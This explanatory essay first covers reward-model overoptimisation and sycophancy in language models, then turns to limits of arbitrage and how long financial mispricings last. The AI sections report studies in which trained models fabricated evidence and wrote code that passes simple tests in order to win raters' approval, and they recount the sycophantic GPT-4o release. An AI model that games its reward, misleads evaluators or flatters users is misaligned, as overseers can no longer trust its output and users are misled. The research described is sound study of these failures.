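This is the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

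### When more selection makes the work worse

In the table, quality keeps rising even as the overestimate grows, so choosing from more outputs is still worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that real reward models can do worse than this. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

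For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped.

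Whether more selection lowers quality depends on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues analyze this for quality that has an upper limit. If errors follow a normal distribution, more selection keeps helping. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, the winner among very many outputs almost always has an enormous error, and its expected quality drops back to the average. The winner can be worse than a random pick if the scores are noisiest for bad outputs.

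Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on tasks with answers a computer could check. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to choose from, clear failures were rare and all occurred in coding tasks. With 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given the question. These results are reassuring for moderate selection, but 32 answers will seldom include an error that occurs once in a thousand, and a model may still learn it during training.

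Noisy ratings make the decline start sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about the rate at which real raters disagree. In that experiment, choosing from more than 16 answers made the results worse. According to earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of the problem presumably remains because models trained on similar ratings share some errors.

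More ratings help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, optimising harder gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent.

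Both scaling studies treat the gold model's scores as the truth. They measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model it imitates, but the gold model may also be wrong.

### Learning the errors that raters miss

Selection chooses among the outputs a model already produces, whereas training changes what it produces. Suppose 60 of every 100 programs a model writes are correct, 20 are obviously broken and 20 have a subtle fault. Raters reject the obviously broken ones and approve the other 80, so training discourages obvious faults. If the model learns to write correct programs instead, the numbers of approved and correct programs both rise by 20. But if those problems are too hard for it, it can more easily learn to replace obvious faults with subtle ones. Raters then approve all 100 programs, although still only 60 work. The ratings no longer distinguish faulty programs from correct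 ones, so further training on them cannot correct the faults.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions from before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Raters' error rate when judging programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. When the researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

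Training made the models' outputs harder to check. The question-answering model selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests without being fully correct.

The programming result is partly a product of the design. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it predictably learned to satisfy simple tests. The question-answering result is stronger evidence because that reward came from ordinary preferences. Even so, raters had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, so they too were judging from part of the work. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old. A stronger model can more often win approval by being right, but its remaining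 mistakes may be harder to spot.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o in April 2025 brought these problems to a product that 500 million people used every week. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had seemed sensible. OpenAI explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

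The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. The small user trial also went well, judging by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than its expert testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

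The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of approval. If users overrate agreeable answers, that error raises a model's score both in training and in the trial, so a good trial result is little evidence that the training score reflected quality.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over that weekend, so ratings may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

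Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to change how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which should help with mistakes that people eventually discover.

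### Do laboratories still train on raw approval?

Developers can reply that no major lab now trains on raw ratings alone. Even the GPT-4o update used rewards for correctness, safety and compliance with OpenAI's written rules, as well as for answers that users liked. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on text generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

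Their test of an Anthropic reward model offers some support for this reply. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices, but the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged answers that took over the user's judgment. Training the model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together may have cancelled the bias in raw ratings.

Still, it sometimes chose such an answer when a better one was available.

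The test has clear limits. Its conversations do not resemble ordinary use, because the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 and kept the 360 that most reliably drew out the behaviour. The AI grader also sometimes classified similar answers differently for no apparent reason. Finally, choosing the best of 32 answers applies fairly mild optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with about 10 in the largest selection experiment by Gao and colleagues. A full training run against the same reward model could therefore still have moved Claude's behaviour in either direction.

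## Why do informed traders not correct a wrong price at once?

Investors who know what a share is worth often leave a wrong price alone, even though they could profit by betting against it. The bet ties up money and can lose heavily before the price corrects.

### Arbitrage in the textbook and in practice

*Arbitrage* means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or something nearly identical, where it is expensive. In the textbook version, the trader needs no money, because the sale pays for the purchase, and takes no risk, because a gain on one side offsets any loss on the other. The buying raises the low price and the selling lowers the high one until the two are equal.

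*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how arbitrage can go wrong even in an almost perfect case. Suppose exchanges in London and Frankfurt trade the same futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell German government bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks at a fixed price on a later date. The price is 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On the delivery date, the arbitrageur uses the bonds from the first contract to fulfil the second, for a guaranteed profit of 5,000 marks.

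The exchanges require deposits, 3,000 marks in London and 3,500 in Frankfurt. If both prices soon move to 242,500, each exchange pays the arbitrageur 2,500 marks and returns the deposit. But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000 while the London price does not change. The Frankfurt exchange then immediately demands 5,000 marks from the arbitrageur to pay the trader on the other side. The gap has doubled to 10,000 marks, so the trade is now a better one to start, but an arbitrageur who cannot find the 5,000 marks has to close it at a loss.

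Most mispriced assets do not even have an identical twin. A trader who thinks one carmaker's shares are too cheap can buy them and bet against another carmaker, but the first company may do badly for reasons of its own. Economists call this *fundamental risk*. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, model its effect on arbitrageurs who dislike risk. In the version that Franzoni (2026) gives in lecture notes also called *Limits of Arbitrage*, the price differs from its expected value by

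α σ² (1 − ρ²) u.

Here u is extra demand that has nothing to do with value, α is the arbitrageurs' dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the asset's payoff, and ρ is the correlation between that payoff and the closest substitute's. If the substitute is perfect, ρ is 1 and the error disappears. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 per cent of the error remains, and with a correlation of 0.5, 75 per cent remains. The extra demand need not be foolish, since funds that track a share index, for example, have to buy any company that joins it.

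### Noise-trader risk

A *noise trader* is an investor who trades on sentiment rather than information about value. Suppose gloomy noise traders have pushed a share worth $100 down to $80. An informed trader who buys it at that price will profit if the price recovers. But the noise traders may become gloomier and push it to $60, and an informed trader who has to sell then loses a quarter of their money despite being right about the value. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, call this danger *noise-trader risk*.

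They isolate it with two assets that pay the same certain dividend r for ever. People can always exchange the first for cash at a price of 1. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what other investors will pay. Each generation of investors buys when young and has to sell when old, so nobody can wait for a better price. The second asset then costs

p = 1 + μ(e − m)/(1 + r) + μm/r − 2γμ²s²/(r(1 + r)²),

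where μ is the proportion of investors who are noise traders, e is their current error about the next price, m and s² are the average and variance of that error, and γ measures how much everybody dislikes risk. The second term reflects the noise traders' current mood and the third their average mood. The last is a discount that investors demand because they don't know what mood the next generation will be in.

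Suppose that half of all investors are noise traders, r is 10 per cent, γ is 1, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The asset then sells for about 0.96 when the noise traders are making no error, and for 0.91 when they are one standard deviation too pessimistic. The possibility of future errors is enough to hold the price below 1, even though the asset's payments carry no risk.

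The economist Milton Friedman argued that such mistakes cannot matter for long, because investors who buy high and sell low lose their money to better-informed ones. De Long and colleagues show that noise traders who are moderately too optimistic can instead earn higher average returns than informed investors, because they hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the reward for bearing a risk that they themselves create. This doesn't quite refute Friedman, because the noise traders' returns also vary more, and most of them could end up poor while a few very rich ones keep the average high.

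Noise-trader risk matters much less to an investor who can wait. It seriously deters an informed investor only if noise traders' mistaken mood may last about as long as the investor's horizon, or longer.

### When losses drive the correctors away

Informed traders often have short horizons because they invest other people's money, and the clients can take it back. Shleifer and Vishny model this situation with three dates and a single unit of one asset. The asset's value, V, becomes public at the third date, and the price then equals V for certain. The informed traders, called arbitrageurs, know V from the start, but their clients do not.

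At the first two dates, pessimistic noise traders spend less on the asset than it is worth. The shortfall is S1 at the first date and S2 at the second. The arbitrageurs begin with funds F1 and spend D1 of them at the first date. If the asset is still too cheap at the second date, they spend all the funds they have left, F2. Because there is only one unit, its price equals all the money that people spend on it:

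p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2.

The funds available at the second date depend on how the first trade has gone:

F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1).

The bracket is the fraction by which the price has fallen, so multiplying it by D1 gives the arbitrageurs' loss. The number a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss, but if a is 2, clients also withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost. In the last two equations, a lower price increases the loss and shrinks the funds, and smaller funds lower the price further.

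Suppose that V = 1, S1 = 0.3 and S2 = 0.4, and that the arbitrageurs invest all their funds at the first date (F1 = D1 = 0.2). The first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90, and the arbitrageurs hold 22 per cent of the asset. The noise traders then become more pessimistic. Shleifer and Vishny work out the case where a is 1.2, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

| Clients' reaction to the loss | Funds at the second date | Price | Share of the asset that arbitrageurs hold |
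|---|---|---|---|
| They replace the lost money | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| They leave the rest invested (a = 1) | 0.17 | 0.77 | 22% |
| They withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 21% |
| They withdraw as much again (a = 2) | 0.12 | 0.72 | 17% |
| They withdraw twice as much again (a = 3) | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The arbitrageurs buy more of the asset as it gets cheaper if clients replace the lost money, but they have to sell if clients withdraw money. They have to sell even though, when a is 1.2, waiting for the third date would now earn them 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent at the first date. When a is 3, the price falls by a third, the clients withdraw the remaining two thirds of their money, and only the noise traders are left to set the price. The error grows from 0.10 to 0.40, so traders who correct prices can have the least money to do so when the error is largest.

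Most of the difference between 0.80 and 0.76 comes from the trading loss itself, since the price is already 0.77 when no client withdraws money. Even if every client stays, the arbitrageurs need new money after a loss to return to full strength.

The clients in this model are rational to think less of a manager whose fund has lost money, because they don't understand its strategy well enough to tell bad luck from bad judgment. Arbitrageurs who foresee this may also hold back at the start. In the example with a at 1.2, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, they invest only 0.174. Compared with investing everything, this lowers the first price from 0.90 to 0.87 but raises the second from 0.76 to 0.78 if the pessimism deepens.

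Clients who react strongly do not always make prices worse. In the model, the price at the second date either recovers completely or moves further from the true value. If it recovered partway, arbitrageurs would profit, which would attract more money and could speed up the rest of the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny therefore claim a clear result only for extreme conditions, when arbitrageurs have already committed all their money and the error grows.

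Something like this happened in the financial crisis. Franzoni's notes describe research with Ben-David and Moussawi on hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. These funds cut their shareholdings by 12 per cent in the sell-off of late 2007 and by 31 per cent in the one of late 2008. Client withdrawals and pressure from lenders together explain 78 per cent of the selling. The funds also closed bets against shares they thought too expensive, so their exit tended to push underpriced shares further below their value and overpriced shares further above it.

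Fear of withdrawals alone can have a similar effect. In newer work that Franzoni summarises, big investors tend to sell a company's shares in the ten days before it reports its earnings, even though shares usually rise over those days. Clients seem to withdraw money after one conspicuous loss, even when the fund has done well enough overall, so managers avoid the risk of such a loss. The selling is heaviest among funds whose clients can leave most easily.

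### Betting against a price that is too high

Anyone who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it. To profit from a share that is too expensive, a trader usually has to *sell it short*, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. The lender charges a fee and may demand the share back early. NBER's *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing* gives the example of a share worth $100 that costs $1 to sell short. Short sellers cannot stop its price from rising to $101, because they would lose money correcting an error smaller than the fee. If they have to pay the dollar every day, the price must fall by a dollar a day for them to break even.

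In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, which made handheld computers. 3Com promised to give its shareholders the rest before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145. It closed at $81.81. At those prices, according to Gromb and Vayanos, the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion.

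The obvious trade was to buy 3Com, sell Palm short and wait. But Lamont and Thaler (2003) explain in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that Palm shares were expensive or impossible to borrow. Franzoni puts the borrowing fee at 30 per cent a year, which would have come to about $24 a share over ten months at the first day's price. Buying a Palm share directly cost $41 more than getting one through 3Com, so the fee alone does not explain the gap. Few Palm shares were available to borrow at any fee, and nobody could be sure when 3Com would hand over the rest of its Palm shares.

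Similar trades could also fail. Franzoni cites a study of 82 such cases. The gap never closed in about 30 per cent of them, for example because one of the companies went bankrupt or another company bought it. In about 15 per cent, lenders demanded their shares back early.

Short-selling costs make a price harder to correct only when it is too high. Other things being equal, informed traders should therefore find it harder to correct excessive optimism than excessive pessimism.

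### Waiting for other traders to act

Informed traders may leave a price wrong even when they have enough money between them to correct it, because none of them knows when the others will act. Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) models a share price that rises quickly for good reasons and then, at some unknown moment, begins to exceed the share's value. Informed traders notice this one after another, and none can tell whether they are among the first or the last. The bubble bursts once a certain proportion of them have sold, or by itself if it reaches a maximum size.

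A trader who sells early misses the gains that are still to come, and one who sells late suffers the crash. It pays to stay in while

h < (g − r)/β,

where h is the chance per month that the bubble bursts, g is its monthly growth, r is the monthly return on safe assets, and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. If the share gains 2 percentage points a month more than safe assets and would lose 40 per cent in a crash, a trader should hold it while the chance of a crash within the month is below 5 per cent.

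Each trader therefore waits for a time after noticing the error. If traders notice it at widely different times, too few ever sell to burst the bubble, and it grows to its maximum size. If they notice it closer together, their selling bursts the bubble sooner, but still well after enough of them know about it to do so. Traders who know that the price is wrong may not know that enough others know it too. In an earlier paper, *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002), Abreu and Brunnermeier call this uncertainty about other traders' timing *synchronisation risk*.

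A public event can end the uncertainty even if it carries no information about value, because many traders see it at once and expect one another to sell. That may be why minor news sometimes sets off a crash. A sudden fall in the price can do the same. But if too few traders sell, the bubble survives, and traders learn that it is younger than they had feared. Those who sold then buy back in, and the bubble is temporarily stronger.

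### Funds that rode the technology bubble

Some of the best-informed investors of the late 1990s bought overpriced technology shares instead of betting against them. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly lists of holdings that large investors must file with the American regulator. When technology shares peaked in March 2000, the most expensive ones made up 31 per cent of the managers' shareholdings, compared with 21 per cent of the whole market. The lists leave out short positions, so they also examined the funds' returns, which were consistent with an overall bet on technology.

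The managers tended to sell individual technology shares before those shares collapsed. They owned 0.54 per cent of the average company one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40 per cent at the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter. With only 12 quarters of data, luck could account for some of this, but it is hard to explain if the managers had no idea that prices were too high.

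A fund manager who avoids overpriced shares can lose clients before prices fall. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management thought technology shares were irrationally expensive and sold virtually all of his in 1999. Prices kept rising, and in the last three months of the year clients withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets, even though Robertson had doubled the notice they had to give. In March 2000, just as prices began to fall, he announced that he would close the fund.

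George Soros's firm, by contrast, raised technology from under 20 per cent of its shareholdings to about 60 per cent in the third quarter of 1999, and new money came in. It was still heavily invested when the crash came. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran its largest fund, had known that the shares were overvalued but misjudged how much longer they would rise. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, referring to the last inning of a baseball game. He resigned in April 2000.

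Robertson's fate fits Shleifer and Vishny's model closely, and Druckenmiller's fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's. But two cases are little evidence of how often either outcome occurs. The funds that Brunnermeier and Nagel studied also held only about 0.3 per cent of American shares, too little to have driven the bubble on their own. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a much larger part of the market. Institutions bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did, then sold broadly in March 2000 while individuals bought faster than before. We would expect this if professionals had been waiting for one another, but they might also have reacted separately to the same bad news.

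### What weakens these limits

An investor whose clients cannot withdraw their money can prevent a large fall in price by spending a small amount. In the worst row of the earlier example, where a is 3, the price falls by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60. Suppose an investor with no clients spends 0.10 at the second date. This exactly offsets the noise traders' extra pessimism, so the price stays at 0.90, the arbitrageurs lose nothing, and their clients have no reason to leave.

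Some traders don't face immediate withdrawals after a loss, because they invest their own fortunes or run hedge funds that forbid withdrawals for one to three years. Older funds with a good record also find it easier to keep clients. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that there is enough of this more stable money when prices are furthest from value, because most specialists have already committed their money by then and outsiders don't understand the market. Clients also dislike being stuck with a manager who may be bad. In 1993, funds that never have to pay their investors back held $20 billion of American shares, while ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion.

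Economists still disagree about this. In an objection quoted in Franzoni's notes, John Cochrane asks why pension funds, endowments and wealthy families don't simply buy when hedge funds have to sell. His own explanation is that everybody becomes more afraid of risk in bad times. Haddad and Muir reply that many markets require expertise and equipment that such investors take a long time to acquire. Haddad and Muir's explanation seems more convincing for complicated bonds than for shares of well-known companies, which anybody can buy.

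Having many independent traders helps too. If thousands of people each make small bets in many different markets, no single loss ruins any of them, and their combined trades still move prices towards value. This works best for errors that affect one share at a time, because a market-wide mood affects all the bets at once. It also requires thousands of people who can recognise the error, and Shleifer and Vishny think that in most markets only a few specialists can. Having many traders doesn't by itself solve the problem of timing. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the bubble disappears only as the differences in when traders notice it shrink to nothing.

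A known settlement date gives informed traders something to wait for. De Long and colleagues point out that if everybody knew when the risky asset in their model would pay out and how much, informed investors would bet almost without limit against any other price. But the asset in Shleifer and Vishny's model has a known settlement date, and its price can still fall to 0.60 before then. The date helps only traders who can hold their positions until it arrives, so a near date helps much more than a distant one.

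Many shares have no such date. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets, which have historically done better than the market. A portfolio of these shares had only about a 60 per cent chance of beating the market over one year. The chance was much higher over five years, but a manager whose clients review the results every year may not be able to wait that long.

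## How long do wrong prices last?

Wrong prices have lasted anywhere from minutes to decades. They usually end sooner when traders can bet against them and know when the bet will pay off. Economists can measure how long an error lasts most reliably when two assets entitle their owners to the same payments, because the two prices should then be equal, whatever the payments are worth.

### Two prices for the same thing

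On 2 March 2000, Palm's first day of trading, 3Com shares closed far below the value of the Palm shares promised to their owners. The prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, although 3Com held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* wrote about the contradiction the next day, but Lamont and Thaler found that it lasted 47 trading days, about nine weeks. It ended when 3Com named a date for handing over the Palm shares and announced that the tax authority had approved the plan.

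Even then, the price was probably still wrong. The day after the announcement, the rest of 3Com had an implied value of about $4 a share, less than its cash and securities had been worth in March. The price was therefore provably wrong for 47 days, and the full correction took longer.

Lamont and Thaler found six such contradictions among 18 companies that sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and promised to distribute the rest. Each contradiction lasted between 2 and 132 trading days before it first disappeared. Four of the six first disappeared before the parent company had announced a distribution date. Lamont and Thaler attribute the slow correction mainly to the difficulty of borrowing shares to sell short.

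Legal barriers can also keep prices wrong. In early 1987 the Taiwan Fund, which traded in New York, cost more than three times as much as the Taiwanese shares it held. Americans could not freely buy those shares. According to *Guilty as charged* (Lamont, 2000), the fund cost more than twice the value of its holdings for ten weeks and more than one and a half times for 30 weeks.

The shares of Royal Dutch and Shell were easy to trade and to sell short, yet they stayed mispriced relative to each other for much longer. The Dutch and British companies had combined their businesses in 1907 and shared the proceeds in a fixed ratio, so their share prices should have kept a fixed ratio too. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found an average gap of 10 per cent between 1980 and 2002. The gap reached 36 per cent in one direction and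 20 per cent in the other, and it did not stay closed when it passed through zero.

Publicity did not close the gap either. Economists had described it by 1990, but it averaged 9.5 per cent from 1980 to 1995 and still averaged 8.5 per cent from 1996 to 2002, according to Reserve Bank of Australia figures in *Examples of Dual Listed Companies and Puzzles in Their Pricing* (2003). It narrowed to 4.7 per cent from late 1999. The companies eliminated it in July 2005 by merging their shares into one.

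Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, tested whether dividends, spending by the parent companies, voting rights, currencies or taxes could explain such gaps. Only taxes explained some of the facts. They suggest that each twin's price may instead respond to the mood of investors in the country where it mostly trades. Consistent with this idea, De Jong and colleagues found that when one country's stock market rose, the twin listed there tended to gain on the other in all 12 pairs they studied.

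De Jong and colleagues simulated a trader who bought the cheaper twin and sold the more expensive one short whenever the gap reached 10 per cent, then closed the position when it fell to 5 per cent. This took four and a half months on average and about five years in the slowest case. In one case, a trader who started at 5 per cent and waited for 1 per cent would have waited almost nine years. The trader could also have large losses on paper while waiting. The gap between the two Unilever shares went from 10 per cent in January 1980 to 5 per cent in May 1983, but it reached 39 per cent in between.

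None of the 112 bets on a 10 per cent gap lost money when the trader had no time limit, but 140 of 288 did when the trader had to close every bet within a month. The simulation leaves out bets that were still open when the data ended, so it probably slightly understates how long and how risky the wait was.

Price gaps closed much faster once traders could foresee an end to them. Six of the pairs announced during the study that they would merge their shares, and all six gaps narrowed sharply around the announcement. In several mergers of this kind, prices did not converge completely at that point. *An Event Study of Announcements of DLC Unifications* (2003) attributes this to uncertainty about the shareholders. When a company's shares trade in two countries and investors can exchange one country's shares for the other's at any time, the two prices usually stay within 1 per cent of each other.

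### Errors across whole markets

Most assets have no twin, so researchers have to infer errors from what prices do later. In *Black was right* (2017), Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues studied commodities, bonds, share indices and currencies, using futures prices since 1960 and spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) since 1800. They removed each price's trend over the previous 20 years and tested whether its past movement predicted its next one. Prices that had risen tended to keep rising over periods of up to about two years, but to fall back over longer periods. If these movements reflect errors, a typical error grows for months and then takes years to shrink.

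The title refers to Fischer Black, an economist who guessed in 1986 that prices are nearly always between half and twice the true value. Bouchaud and colleagues use a short calculation to estimate how long an error of that order lasts. A price that moves at random typically drifts by its yearly volatility multiplied by the square root of the number of years. For an asset with a volatility of 20 per cent, a drift of 50 per cent therefore takes about

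(0.5 / 0.2)² = 6.25 years.

Strictly, this is how long a price takes to drift that far. Bouchaud and colleagues use this time as a rough guide to how long the return takes, reasoning that the forces pulling a price back are weak until the error is large. They also fitted a model in which prices gradually return to their trend. Its time constant was 8 years for spot prices and 16 for futures, so without new disturbances half of an error would disappear in about 5.5 or 11 years, respectively. Neither figure is precise. The futures data contain only about seven separate five-year periods after the first 20 years, which are used to calculate the trend.

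The calculation also treats a price's own trend as a stand-in for value. Van Binsbergen, Boons and colleagues, in *Dynamic asset (mis)pricing*, instead estimate value from what shareholders later received. They sorted American shares by 57 characteristics that earlier research had linked to unusual returns, such as size, profitability and recent performance. For each characteristic they divided the shares into ten groups and followed each group for 15 years. A group's estimated value V is

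V = dividends over 15 years + price at the end,

with each payment discounted for the delay and for risk. The *price wedge* is log(P/V), where P is the price at the start. Suppose a group of shares costs $100, its dividends are worth $30 in today's terms, and its final price is worth $50. Its value was then $80, and the wedge is log(100/80), or about 22 per cent too high.

One group's later payments could reflect luck, so van Binsbergen and colleagues repeated the calculation for groups formed in every month from 1964 to 2002 and averaged the results. Averaging helps less than the number of months suggests, because the 15-year periods overlap and the data, which run to 2017, cover only about three and a half separate ones. The method also assumes that the market as a whole is correctly priced, so it can detect that one kind of share is too expensive compared with others, but not that investors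 have become too optimistic about all of them.

### Profits that make prices worse

A trader can profit from a wrong price while pushing it further from the share's true value. Shares that have recently done badly tend to keep doing badly for a while, an effect called *momentum*. Van Binsbergen and colleagues estimate that the worst recent performers were already underpriced by 22 per cent on average, yet in the following month they returned about 1 percentage point less than their risk would predict. Short sellers made money, and their selling helped push the low prices even lower.

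Van Binsbergen and colleagues call such patterns *build-up anomalies*. In a *resolution anomaly*, the unusual return comes from the pricing error shrinking. The best-known example is value shares, whose price is low compared with the company's accounting value. They were about 37 per cent too cheap, and buyers profited as the price recovered. About a third of the most extreme groups showed the build-up pattern.

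The errors also changed at different speeds. For value shares, about half of the wedge between the cheapest and most expensive groups remained after six years. The wedge for momentum grew for about a year, then shrank, and was still close to its original size after five years. The wedge between more and less profitable companies grew for about five years before it began to shrink. The estimate for value shares is close to the 5.5 years implied by Bouchaud and colleagues' model of spot prices, but the methods are so different that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

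Estimates for individual companies show similar delays. Of companies in the most overpriced tenth, 68 per cent were still there a year later and 29 per cent five years later. Apple's shares were about 35 per cent too cheap in 1997 and about 20 per cent too expensive in 1999, and they took another three years to return to their estimated value. The estimates are based on each company's characteristics, such as its size and recent returns, so the delays partly reflect how slowly those characteristics change.

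All these speeds depend on the assumption that the errors vanish after 15 years. In *Dynamic Asset (Mis)Pricing*, his slides for a conference discussion of the paper, Lazarus (2022) points out that a fixed cutoff will underestimate a lasting error, especially in companies whose profits lie far in the future. He concludes that this does not seem to be a serious problem here, because the largest errors occur mostly in shares that pay off relatively early. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 years give similar results. The assumption might still push the estimates towards zero as the fifteenth year approaches, so van Binsbergen and colleagues rechecked the first five years using a fresh 15-year window at each date. The errors shrank at about the same pace.

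### Risk, luck or error?

Nobody observes fundamental value directly, so an apparent pricing error may not be one. If value shares are riskier than other shares, investors will pay less for them and earn more on average, even when every price is right. The economist Eugene Fama calls this the *joint-hypothesis problem*. Any test of whether prices are right also tests the researcher's theory of how much return investors should get for taking risk, and if the test fails, either the prices or the theory could be wrong.

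The choice of theory affects the price wedges. The main estimates account only for the risk that a share falls with the whole market. According to Lazarus, a well-known theory with two further risk factors, one of them based on value shares themselves, reduces the wedge between the extreme value groups from 54 to 36 per cent. Yet a theory with six factors triples the average squared wedge across all the groups. Lazarus also notes that a similar measure of mispricing, from another study, correlates well with how much shares move with the market over long periods. At least some of the wedge could therefore be a reward for long-term risk. Six years is a reasonable estimate of how long value shares take to make up half of the difference, but it is less certain that the difference was a pricing mistake.

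The other possible explanation is luck. Researchers have tried hundreds of ways of sorting shares, and some will appear to predict returns by chance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff tested 97 published patterns on data from after the periods originally studied. Compared with those original periods, returns were 26 per cent lower before publication and 58 per cent lower after it. Chance findings can account for at most about the first 26 per cent. Much of the further decline presumably came from investors who read the research and traded on it. This suggests that most of the patterns were real and that informed traders reduced the profits without eliminating them.

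However, lower profits do not prove that prices became more accurate. If more traders chase momentum, the profit per trader falls because prices reach the wrong level sooner. The same decline would suggest a faster correction only for resolution anomalies.

The price wedges are fairly stable over time. Estimates from the first half of the data correlate at 0.77 with those from the second half, which would be unlikely if the estimates were mostly luck. But Lazarus argues that the published tests probably overstate how certain the individual wedges are, and that the results are no longer statistically significant when the shares are sorted into three groups instead of ten.

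Neither objection applies much to the twin shares of Royal Dutch and Shell. The two shares gave their owners the same payments and so carried the same business risk, and a price gap that averaged 10 per cent over two decades was not due to chance.

### Prices with a date on which they must be right

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 70 cents therefore suggests a 70 per cent chance. Prices are *calibrated* if events priced at 70 cents happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other price. Every contract has a settlement date, after which nobody can dispute what it was worth.

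Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms, to see how calibration changes as that date approaches. For a contract at price p, Le estimates

odds of the event = c × [p / (1 − p)]^b.

If b and c are both 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. On Kalshi, b averaged 1.32 across kinds of event and sizes of trade more than a month before settlement, and 0.99 in the last hour. With c at 1, a 70-cent price therefore meant about a 75 per cent chance more than a month before settlement and about 70 per cent in the last hour.

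The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Value of b on Kalshi | More than a month before | 2 to 7 days before | 12 to 24 hours before | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| Sports | 1.74 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
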